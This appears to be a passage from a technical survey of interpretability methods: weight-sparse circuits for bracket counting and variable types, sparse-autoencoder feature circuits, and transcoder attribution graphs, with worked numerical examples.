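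The circuit therefore measures the density of open brackets, which tracks nesting depth only among contexts of similar length. In the invented example, the circuit fails on a nested list once the context reaches 27 tokens, where the average is 2/27, or about 0.074. At 40 tokens the average is 0.05, the same as for the flat list at 20 tokens.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes a related algorithm that people wrote by hand. 

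In the version this 2023 paper reviews, a head also attends equally to all tokens, but opening brackets count as positive and closing brackets as negative, so the head's output is the depth divided by the number of tokens so far. An MLP then undoes the division and maps each depth to a separate vector. OpenAI's circuit compares the average with a fixed cutoff, without correcting for the number of tokens.

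### Two attacks that the bracket circuit predicts

If this account is right, two kinds of input should cause the model to make mistakes. Stray open brackets before a flat list should raise the average and lead the model to treat the list as nested. In the invented example, a five-token comment containing one open bracket brings the average for the flat list to 2/25 = 0.08, just above the cutoff. A very long nested list should be mistaken for a flat one, because its length lowers the average.

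Both attacks worked. Gao and colleagues put a code comment with an unmatched open bracket before a flat list, and the model closed the list with two brackets. They also tested nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the depth channel's activation fell and the unpruned model began to predict a single bracket. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a low task loss after pruning, because the explanation predicted specific mistakes on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit, and the unpruned model made them. Testing the unpruned model matters because Drori found that nodes in other weight-sparse models can change roles after pruning.

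The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse models. The sparse circuit led to a correct prediction about dense models whose circuits nobody had traced. This doesn't show that the dense models average brackets in the same way, since other mechanisms could also get worse as a list gets longer.

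*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes one such mechanism, based on errors with balanced parentheses in dense models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. It found many attention heads and neurons that each independently promote an answer. Some promote the correct answer across a wide range of inputs, others are unreliable, and the model errs when the unreliable ones outweigh the rest. A long list could plausibly shift that balance without any single averaging head. Telling the two explanations apart would require finding a depth signal inside the dense models and checking whether it shrinks as the list gets longer.

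### What the bracket diagram leaves out

The simplest drawing of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues reached that size by removing working parts and rescaling two nodes to compensate. Attention layer 3 also writes to the depth channel, and its contribution closely follows that of layer 2. The final MLP also helps turn the nested-list signal into logits.

They argue that both parts are redundant. Replacing layer 3's contribution to the depth channel with a linear function of layer 2's raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. A similar replacement for the final MLP raised the loss by 0.000058, compared with 0.000269 for deletion. In each case, the replacement did about a fifth as much damage as deletion. This supports treating the parts mostly as amplifiers, although the remaining damage means that they also do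 something else. Gao and colleagues warn that using rescaling freely can hide superposition.

The label "nesting depth" also leaves out some detail. Gao and colleagues tried restricting each node's activation to one of only two values, often without ruining performance on the task. This did not work for a bracket-counting node because it has three meaningful levels, for positions outside any list, inside one list and inside two. An explanation of such a node has to cover how strongly it activates as well as when.

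Somani tested short programs meant to summarise the behaviour of OpenAI's quote and bracket circuits. For each task, Somani trained a small network to imitate the circuit's answers on a limited set of abstract inputs, then used a solver to search for inputs on which the program and the network disagreed. The bracket program matched the network on the whole set. The quote program had matched every example used to fit it, but the solver found that it failed on a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, where the circuit chose a single quote and the program chose a double one. This refutes Somani's summary, not OpenAI's nine-edge explanation, but it shows that a description can fit all the examples and still be wrong. The bracket proof covers only the limited set of inputs, so it is compatible with the failures on long lists.

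### Tracking a variable's type

The third task is the set-or-string task with the variable always named `current`. When the variable is a set, the first line is `current = set()`, and the model must predict `.add` after a later `current`.

One attention step isn't enough to give the later `current` its type. It could find the earlier `current` by matching names, but that token has no information about the type, because it comes before `set()` and a transformer of this kind passes information only forwards. The type information is at `set()`, which doesn't contain the name needed for a match.

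The model appears to solve this in two copying steps. First, a head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the name `current` onto the `set()` token, which then holds both the name and the type. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key to find the `set()` token, then copies the type to the final position.

Gao and colleagues trace this route through one query-key channel and one value channel in the first head, and three query-key channels and two value channels in the second. Not every channel has a clear meaning, so the two-copy story describes what the heads do together but doesn't explain every number passing through them. OpenAI says that such partial explanations still predict the model's behaviour, but Gao and colleagues describe no attack based on this circuit comparable to the two based on the bracket circuit.

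The task also limits the result, because a circuit found for one fixed variable name may not work for others. Changing the name, or giving two variables different types in the same program, would test whether the model has a general way to link names to types.

### Reading a circuit without task data

In all three cases, Gao and colleagues found where to look by first pruning on a known task. They hope that people will eventually be able to skip this step by labelling nodes from ordinary text and following their edges, so they counted all the edges connecting each circuit's main parts to the rest of the model, including those the circuit doesn't use.

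| Circuit | Parts counted | All edges on those parts | Prospects without task data, according to Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Optimistic |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 on parts left out of the account | Likely difficult |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | May be difficult |

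A reader who didn't know the task would have 32 other edges to rule out or explain in the string circuit, which is manageable compared with the thousands of edges on a single dense neuron. The bracket circuit would be much harder, with about 47 edges on each of its six channels and another 1,217 on 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the final MLP. The researchers could set aside those 11 channels and 48 neurons because they had a task on which to test whether these parts were redundant. Without a task, a reader would have to rule out or explain all 1,500 edges.

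The variable-type circuit is much harder to explain than the string circuit, and the number of edges is only part of the reason. Its channels average about 14 edges each, not many more than the 10 or so per part in the string circuit, but they lack clear individual meanings.

Automated labelling has made some progress on this problem. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds to numbers in one of OpenAI's models, and obtained a separate description for each of its nine nonzero input weights. Several descriptions distinguished numbers by length, with different weights for one, two and three digits. These descriptions are more detailed than the label "detects numbers", and obtaining them did not require a specific task.

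But their descriptions rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none involved tracking a state, such as being inside an open string. Bracket depth is such a state, and in OpenAI's circuit it also depends on the length of the whole context. A reader who labelled the depth channel from short snippets could easily miss the averaging that made both attacks possible.

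## Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in dense models

Most neurons and channels in a dense model have no clear meaning by themselves, so they make poor units for circuits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features instead, and later studies still follow their method. They started with Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with about 70 million parameters, and added Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, in the version published in 2025.

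In both models, recovering half of the performance on a grammar task took far fewer features than neurons. But the features alone can't reproduce what the model does, so the circuits also have to include whatever the SAEs fail to explain. A 2026 study also found that the important features vary a lot between examples of the same task.

### Splicing SAEs into a model

Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M: one for the token embeddings, and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE has 32,768 features, 64 times the model's width of 512. For Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, with about 16,000 features at each site.

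An SAE's reconstruction x̂ is only approximate, so Marks and colleagues add back the error that it leaves:

x = x̂ + ε(x)

The right-hand side equals x exactly, so substituting it for x at all 19 sites doesn't change the model's output. The substitution makes every feature at every token position a node, along with every error term.

### Choosing nodes and edges

To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A score m compares two possible next words, in this case log P(are) − log P(is). The effect of a node is the change in m on the first prompt under activation patching from the second. Patching hundreds of thousands of features separately would take far too long, so they estimate the effect from a gradient:

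effect of a ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a₂ − a₁)

where a₁ and a₂ are the node's values on the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every node at once.

As an invented example, suppose a "singular noun" feature has the value 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and m falls by 0.4 for each unit of the feature. The estimated effect of changing the feature from 3 to 0 is −0.4 × (0 − 3) = 1.2 nats towards "are".

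The simple estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten points between the two prompts, which takes more compute but corrects most of the underestimation.

They score an edge in a similar way. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d, the estimate is

effect of the edge ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u₂ − u₁)

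with any nodes between u and d held fixed. If the singular feature raises a "singular verb" feature by 0.5 per unit, and m falls by 0.6 per unit of that second feature, the edge has an effect of −0.6 × 0.5 × −3 = 0.9. Three quarters of the noun feature's total effect then passes through this edge.

The last step is to keep the nodes and edges whose average effect exceeds a threshold. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues kept nodes above 0.1 and edges above 0.01 for agreement across a relative clause, and used higher thresholds for simple agreement.

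An edge between two features is an estimate for a particular set of prompts, whereas each edge in OpenAI's circuits is a single weight. If a feature edge runs through an MLP, the factor ∂d/∂u sums paths through all of that layer's neurons, so the diagram doesn't show how the MLP produces the effect.

### The subject-verb agreement task

The main test asks whether a model chooses a singular or plural verb to match its subject. It uses four sentence structures:

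| Structure | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

In the last two structures, a noun that differs in number from the subject can come between the subject and its verb, so matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong answer.

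Marks and colleagues measure the sufficiency of a circuit C, which they call faithfulness, as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers the model's whole preference for the right verb, and 0 means that it does no better than no circuit at all.

They ablate a node by setting it to its average at the same token position across the task's own sentences. This test is less demanding than Gao and colleagues' method of averaging over all of the pretraining data, because the circuit doesn't have to compute what the agreement sentences have in common, such as the position of the relative clause.

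The evaluation also skips the first third of each circuit, because nodes in the early layers usually respond to specific words, and the held-out sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how the circuit detects whether a noun is singular or plural.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-circuit nodes that recover most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
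| Neurons needed to recover half | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit annotated by hand | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Feature circuits need about 15 times fewer nodes than neuron circuits in the small model and about 100 times fewer in the larger one. These ratios overstate the advantage of features, partly because some nodes in the feature circuits are error terms. Each error term is a whole vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and Marks and colleagues say that these nodes can't be fairly compared with neurons.

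The neuron baseline is also weak, because it counts any single coordinate of the SAEs' input vectors as a neuron, including residual channels, which have no privileged meaning in a dense model. MLP neurons would be a stronger baseline, since Arora and colleagues found them to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.

Marks and colleagues measure completeness by testing whether a circuit is necessary, with an ideal score of 0. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated performance on the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

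### What the annotated circuits show

The hand-annotated circuits are for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, and both models appear to use two routes. In the first, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote verbs that match it. The second also begins by detecting the subject's number, but features that mark the clause's boundaries help move this information to the clause's last word, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that track the number of the noun heading the current phrase and stay active until the phrase ends.

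In Pythia-70M, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share more than 85 percent of their features, so the model seems to treat both mostly as material to skip over.

These circuits are informative descriptions of a dense model, but they cover only part of its behaviour. The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it leaves out about four fifths of the model's preference for the right verb. Circuits of about 100 nodes recover most of the performance on average over the four structures. Agreement across a relative clause is probably among the harder structures, which would help explain the lower figure. Many of the 86 nodes are also in the early layers, which the evaluation skips.

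The features were easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an online community of machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of Pythia-70M's features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. Features with large effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, and the corresponding neurons 30.2.

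### Using a circuit to edit a classifier

A more practical test of the feature labels is to use them to change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of each model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then found a feature circuit for the classifier, read the label of each feature, and ablated the features that seemed irrelevant to profession.

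The Pythia-70M circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession from 61.9 to 88.5 percent on a balanced test set. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. Retraining the final layer on the same biased data raised accuracy at predicting profession to 93.1 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for a classifier trained on balanced data.

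In Gemma-2-2B, the ablation alone did some damage, and accuracy reached only 76.0 percent. Retraining raised it to 95.0 percent, again as good as training on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect in either model.

The circuit was useful here without being complete, because it only had to contain most of the features that carried gender, with labels accurate enough for a person to recognise them. A circuit meant to explain how a model reaches its answers has to meet a higher standard.

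### Hundreds of nodes or thousands

Gao and colleagues attribute thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in dense models, but they don't say how they got these figures. The circuits that Marks and colleagues annotated have only 86 and 223 nodes, and about 100 or 500 nodes recover most of the performance on agreement.

Both descriptions can be right, because a circuit's size depends on the thresholds chosen. High thresholds give small circuits that leave out much of the behaviour, and lower ones add many nodes with small effects. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, from 3,655 pairs among 86 nodes to 499,500 among 1,000. A circuit of a thousand nodes or more could plausibly have hundreds of thousands of edges, but the 86-node annotated circuit in Pythia-70M could not. Gao and colleagues are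 probably describing circuits that recover nearly all of the model's performance.

Some of the difference from OpenAI's own circuits also comes from counting, because the agreement circuits count a feature separately at each token position.

The two papers also use different standards for success. OpenAI's usual target loss of 0.15 corresponds to a lead of 1.82 nats for the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose the full model's lead for the right verb is 6 nats and the empty circuit's is zero. A circuit with a lead of 1.82 nats would then have a faithfulness of only 0.30 on the scale of Marks and colleagues. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 would have a lead of 1.26 nats, or a probability of about 78 percent for the right answer, compared with 86 percent at OpenAI's target loss.

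So the score of 0.21 may be closer to OpenAI's standard than it looks, and a circuit that meets that standard may still lack much of the full model's confidence. Comparing them would require both scores for the same circuit.

### What the error terms carry

The Pythia-70M SAEs fail to explain between 1 percent of the variance, at one MLP layer, and 17 percent, at one attention layer. These percentages don't show how much the missing part matters for a given task, because a direction with little variance can still carry the information that determines which of two verbs the model predicts.

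Marks and colleagues tested this by removing error nodes from their circuits. Removing the residual-stream error terms severely impaired performance, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written, so an error there can drop information that an earlier SAE had captured.

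A feature circuit that includes every feature and error term is complete in the sense that it reproduces the dense model exactly, but its error nodes mark places where something relevant happens that the SAE can't describe. Removing the error terms leaves only features that someone could try to label, though the resulting graph is a different and less capable model. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions also generally worsens next-token prediction.

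Ablating a few features eliminated performance even when all the error terms (the unexplained remainder) stayed in place. The features are therefore necessary for the task, but they are not sufficient without the error terms.

Circuits in weight-sparse models have no such remainder, because their nodes are the model's own neurons and channels. Everything outside the circuit is also a neuron or channel that researchers could inspect, although the nodes may still be hard to interpret.

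### Do the same features recur across examples?

Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over many prompts, so if half the prompts depend on one set of features and half on another, the circuit will contain both sets, although no single prompt uses all of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests for this, and also tests whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others.

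The study used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task of Wang and colleagues, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. Its main experiments covered attention heads, whole MLP blocks and single MLP neurons in five models. The study then repeated these experiments with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the example's circuit is the top 10 percent of nodes by estimated effect. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these circuits. Consistency, or reuse, is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

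To test specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples. They then subtracted the average loss that ablating each of the other five circuits caused on the same task. A difference near zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on the circuits of unrelated tasks.

| Gemma-2-2B | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | SAE features |
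|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the whole model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task's circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

The same attention heads and MLP blocks matter for almost every example of a task, but they also matter for every other task. Neurons and SAE features are much more task-specific, but most of those that matter for one example don't matter for the next example of the same task. SAE features show nearly the same trade-off as neurons, although they were meant to be better units.

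Most of the features' advantage over neurons in reuse comes from addition, where reuse was 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. Over the other five tasks, reuse averaged about 13 percent for features and 10 percent for neurons. Li and Subramani tried a dictionary four times as large on three tasks, and it didn't increase reuse on any of them.

The feature circuits are about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, and removing them does similar damage. However, part of the size difference comes from the setup. An example's neuron circuit is the top 10 percent of all neurons, or about 24,000 neurons. Its feature circuit is the top 10 percent of only those features that differ between the two prompts in a pair, or about 1,100 to 3,100 features. The feature circuits were therefore already much smaller before anyone checked which nodes recur.

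The circuits are also only partly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 percent of it on the multiple-choice tasks, but ablating another task's circuit still removed 26 to 31 percent. The ablations had almost no effect on the other two tasks. The Boolean logic result is uninformative because the model answered only about half of the two-choice questions correctly.

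The problem is clearest in the Mary-and-John task, where ablating all 256 features in the circuit left accuracy at 100 percent. But ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

A model may use the same procedure on every example even when few features recur across them. If the dictionary has separate features for "Mary" and "Alice", that procedure will use different features whenever the names change. Marks and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when they had to skip the early layers on sentences with new words. When few features recur, a list of the recurring ones can miss the step that produces the answer. To describe that step, a circuit would have to group features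 by role, such as "the name that occurred once".

These results are limited evidence about feature circuits. Li and Subramani used SAEs only on the residual stream, and these left between 6 and 53 percent of the variance on the task prompts unexplained, depending on the layer. They also kept each error term fixed at its original value during the ablations, so the ablated model still received some information about the original prompt. They may therefore have underestimated how necessary the features are.

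They did not test a weight-sparse model. Gao and colleagues choose one set of nodes for all prompts in a task, so every prompt shares the same circuit, but some of its nodes may not matter on every prompt. Applying the same two tests to OpenAI's models would show whether sparse weights avoid the trade-off between consistency and specificity.

### When an SAE can stand in for the model

Keeping the error terms leaves open whether the SAE's reconstruction is good enough without them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) address this question with a statistical guarantee in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They replace one layer's activation with its SAE reconstruction, discard the error, and run the later layers as usual. They then use this altered model to derive an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss.

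First they run a set of calibration texts and collect every feature that is among the k most active at some point. This gives a pool of features, and they build a restricted version of the altered model that can use only those. The bound is

loss of the original model ≤ loss of the restricted model + reconstruction gap + Δ × mismatch rate

The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with unrestricted SAE reconstructions. The mismatch rate is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that such a text could cause. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate all three terms on new texts and add a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as more texts are used.

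Measuring the original model's loss directly would give a tighter bound but no information about the SAE. The longer route tests the SAE because it fails when the reconstruction loses too much. They count a bound as meaningful if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, and they obtained meaningful bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

This test is easy to pass. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. If a restricted model had a loss of 6 bits and the other terms added 5, the bound of 11 bits would pass, even though the reconstruction might have damaged the model badly. Because the bound concerns average loss over ordinary text, a reconstruction could also pass while losing the information needed for subject-verb agreement, which affects only a small share of tokens. Bandyopadhyay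 and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and make none about what individual features mean or cause.

The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time, whereas Marks and colleagues insert SAEs at 19 sites in Pythia-70M and at three sites in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Errors at many sites can compound, so good results on each layer separately wouldn't show that the reconstructions work together.

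In Llama-3-8B, later layers were much easier to certify than early and middle ones. Their SAE reconstructions were more accurate, and the remaining layers amplified the errors less. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less, so the pattern isn't general. Where it holds, it is inconvenient for circuit research, because an SAE can replace activations most safely near the end of the model, after most of the computation that a circuit should explain has taken place.

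## Transcoder attribution graphs in dense models

Transcoders remove the original MLPs from the paths between features. Dunefsky and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effect of one feature on a later one then factors into a weight that is the same for every input and the earlier feature's activation on the prompt.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, developed this into a general method. It produces an attribution graph for a single prompt, which is a diagram of the features that led to the next token and how strongly they influenced one another. Some of these graphs are readable accounts of how a production model reached a single answer, but circuits that hold for every prompt are much harder to obtain.

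### Features that write to several layers

Successive layers of a dense model often strengthen the same feature. When each layer has its own transcoder, the attribution graph shows that feature as a new node at each of these layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

They therefore use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer ℓ's output is

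ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where a(1) holds the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and D(1→ℓ) is the matrix through which they write to layer ℓ. A feature is active only if its input exceeds a learned threshold. Above the threshold it passes the input on unchanged, and below it the output is zero. This function is known as JumpReLU.

Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty for each feature:

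λ tanh(c ‖d‖ a)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer version reduced the whole chain to features in layer 1.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7 percent.

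### A copy of the model for one prompt

A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's output and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

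A model that disagrees this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token, as Marks and colleagues do in their SAE circuits, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values in the original model. These changes guarantee that the local model reproduces the original output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

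Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature on the next linear. Between the output of feature s and the input of feature t, the signal only passes through additions and multiplications by constants, so the edge between them is

edge from s to t = a(s) × w(s→t)

The edge weight w(s→t) is the sum of the contributions along every path from s to t that passes through no other feature, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The weights of a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. For example, if two features contribute 2.0 and 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 4.0, and features account for seven eighths of it.

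The nodes of the graph are active features, token embeddings, errors and output logits. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

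B = A + A² + A³ + …

They keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. For a prompt that asks for the rest of the acronym of "International Advanced Security Group", the choice of threshold had these effects:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
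|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than this, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People then group related features by hand and draw only the groups that seem most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that detect a maths problem.

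### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

One of their main examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with the single token "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to construct the acronym. The graph shows this happening in four steps:

1. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" become active at those words. Three separate features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters here is that the word begins with D.
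2. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt. There it activates features that promote a letter in a particular position: D first, A second and G third.
3. Some of these letter features activate features that promote "DA" followed by another letter, which help to activate features for "DAG" as a whole.
4. The "DAG" features raise the logit of the correct token. Features that detect an acronym beginning with N also raise it.

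Each group of word features also has a shortcut to the answer, a direct edge that goes only through attention heads. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't cover.

To test the account, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its normal activation in the original model. Doing this to a word's features weakened the matching letter features, and doing it to either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features. But reversing the "DA" features barely changed the answer's logit. Reversing the group for a second letter A, which contains only one feature, also had little effect on the logit until the researchers made the intervention five times stronger.

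These tests are less strict than they may appear. With the attention patterns frozen, an intervention on one feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the next, because the edge between them was calculated as that same effect. The tests are informative mainly about whether the change carries through several steps to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also report that they often have to set feature activations well below zero to change the output, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

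Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested the method more convincingly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use the direct and two-step routes at once.

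### How much of the answer a graph explains

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained error. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the answer. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of all influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features alone.

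| Transcoder | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 18-layer model | One example | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 18-layer model | Same example | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer, Qwen3-8B-Base | Average of 100 | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The first two rows come from Ameisen and colleagues. The third comes from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study of an open model with 36 layers. The study replaces the learned thresholds with a rule that keeps each token's 360 strongest features across all layers combined.

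The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 90 percent of its input from non-error nodes and each path has four steps, the completeness score is 0.90 but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Path length could also explain most of the gap in replacement scores between the two kinds of transcoder. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising their completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, to those powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, both close to the replacement scores in the table.

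Neither score shows whether the features interact as the original model's parts do. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating features in the original model. The measured effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. In a broader test, they perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects on the next few layers than for long chains of effects.

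Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one unsuccessful case, a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

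### Explaining where attention heads look

Gao and colleagues name three limits of transcoder attribution graphs when they argue for weight-sparse training. The graphs don't fully explain attention patterns, the weights between features across all prompts are noisy, and clean circuits exist only for single prompts. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge all three limits and have since worked on the first two.

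The original attribution graphs don't show why attention heads attend to particular words. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain in this example.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in this step by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Suppose feature i has activation x(i) and direction u(i) at the token that attends, and feature j has activation y(j) and direction v(j) at the token it might attend to. If W combines the head's query and key matrices, then

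score = sum over all pairs of x(i) y(j) × (u(i) · W v(j)) + terms for constants and errors

With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers look at the largest.

In the Aunt Sally example, they found two copying steps. First, some heads match features for a first name with features for a title before a name, and copy "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. That token then carries a feature meaning "name of an aunt or uncle". When "Aunt" appears again, other heads attend to tokens with features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match made the model predict generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

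This closely resembles the two copying steps OpenAI's sparse model uses to track a variable's type. Gao and colleagues could trace those steps through a few channels in two heads, but Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, partly because other heads compensated for the ones they changed.

Which attention head carries an edge also matters. Haiku used similar banana features when asked whether a banana is yellow and when asked whether it is red, but different heads carried them. One set of heads attends when the colour fits the object and leads to "yes", and another attends when it doesn't and leads to "no". A graph that only adds up the heads' effects can't show this difference.

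There are too many possible routes through successive attention heads between two distant transcoder features to list them all. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by putting an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLPs again and are no longer linear, and linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. They chose this option because the alternatives they tried accumulated more error across layers.

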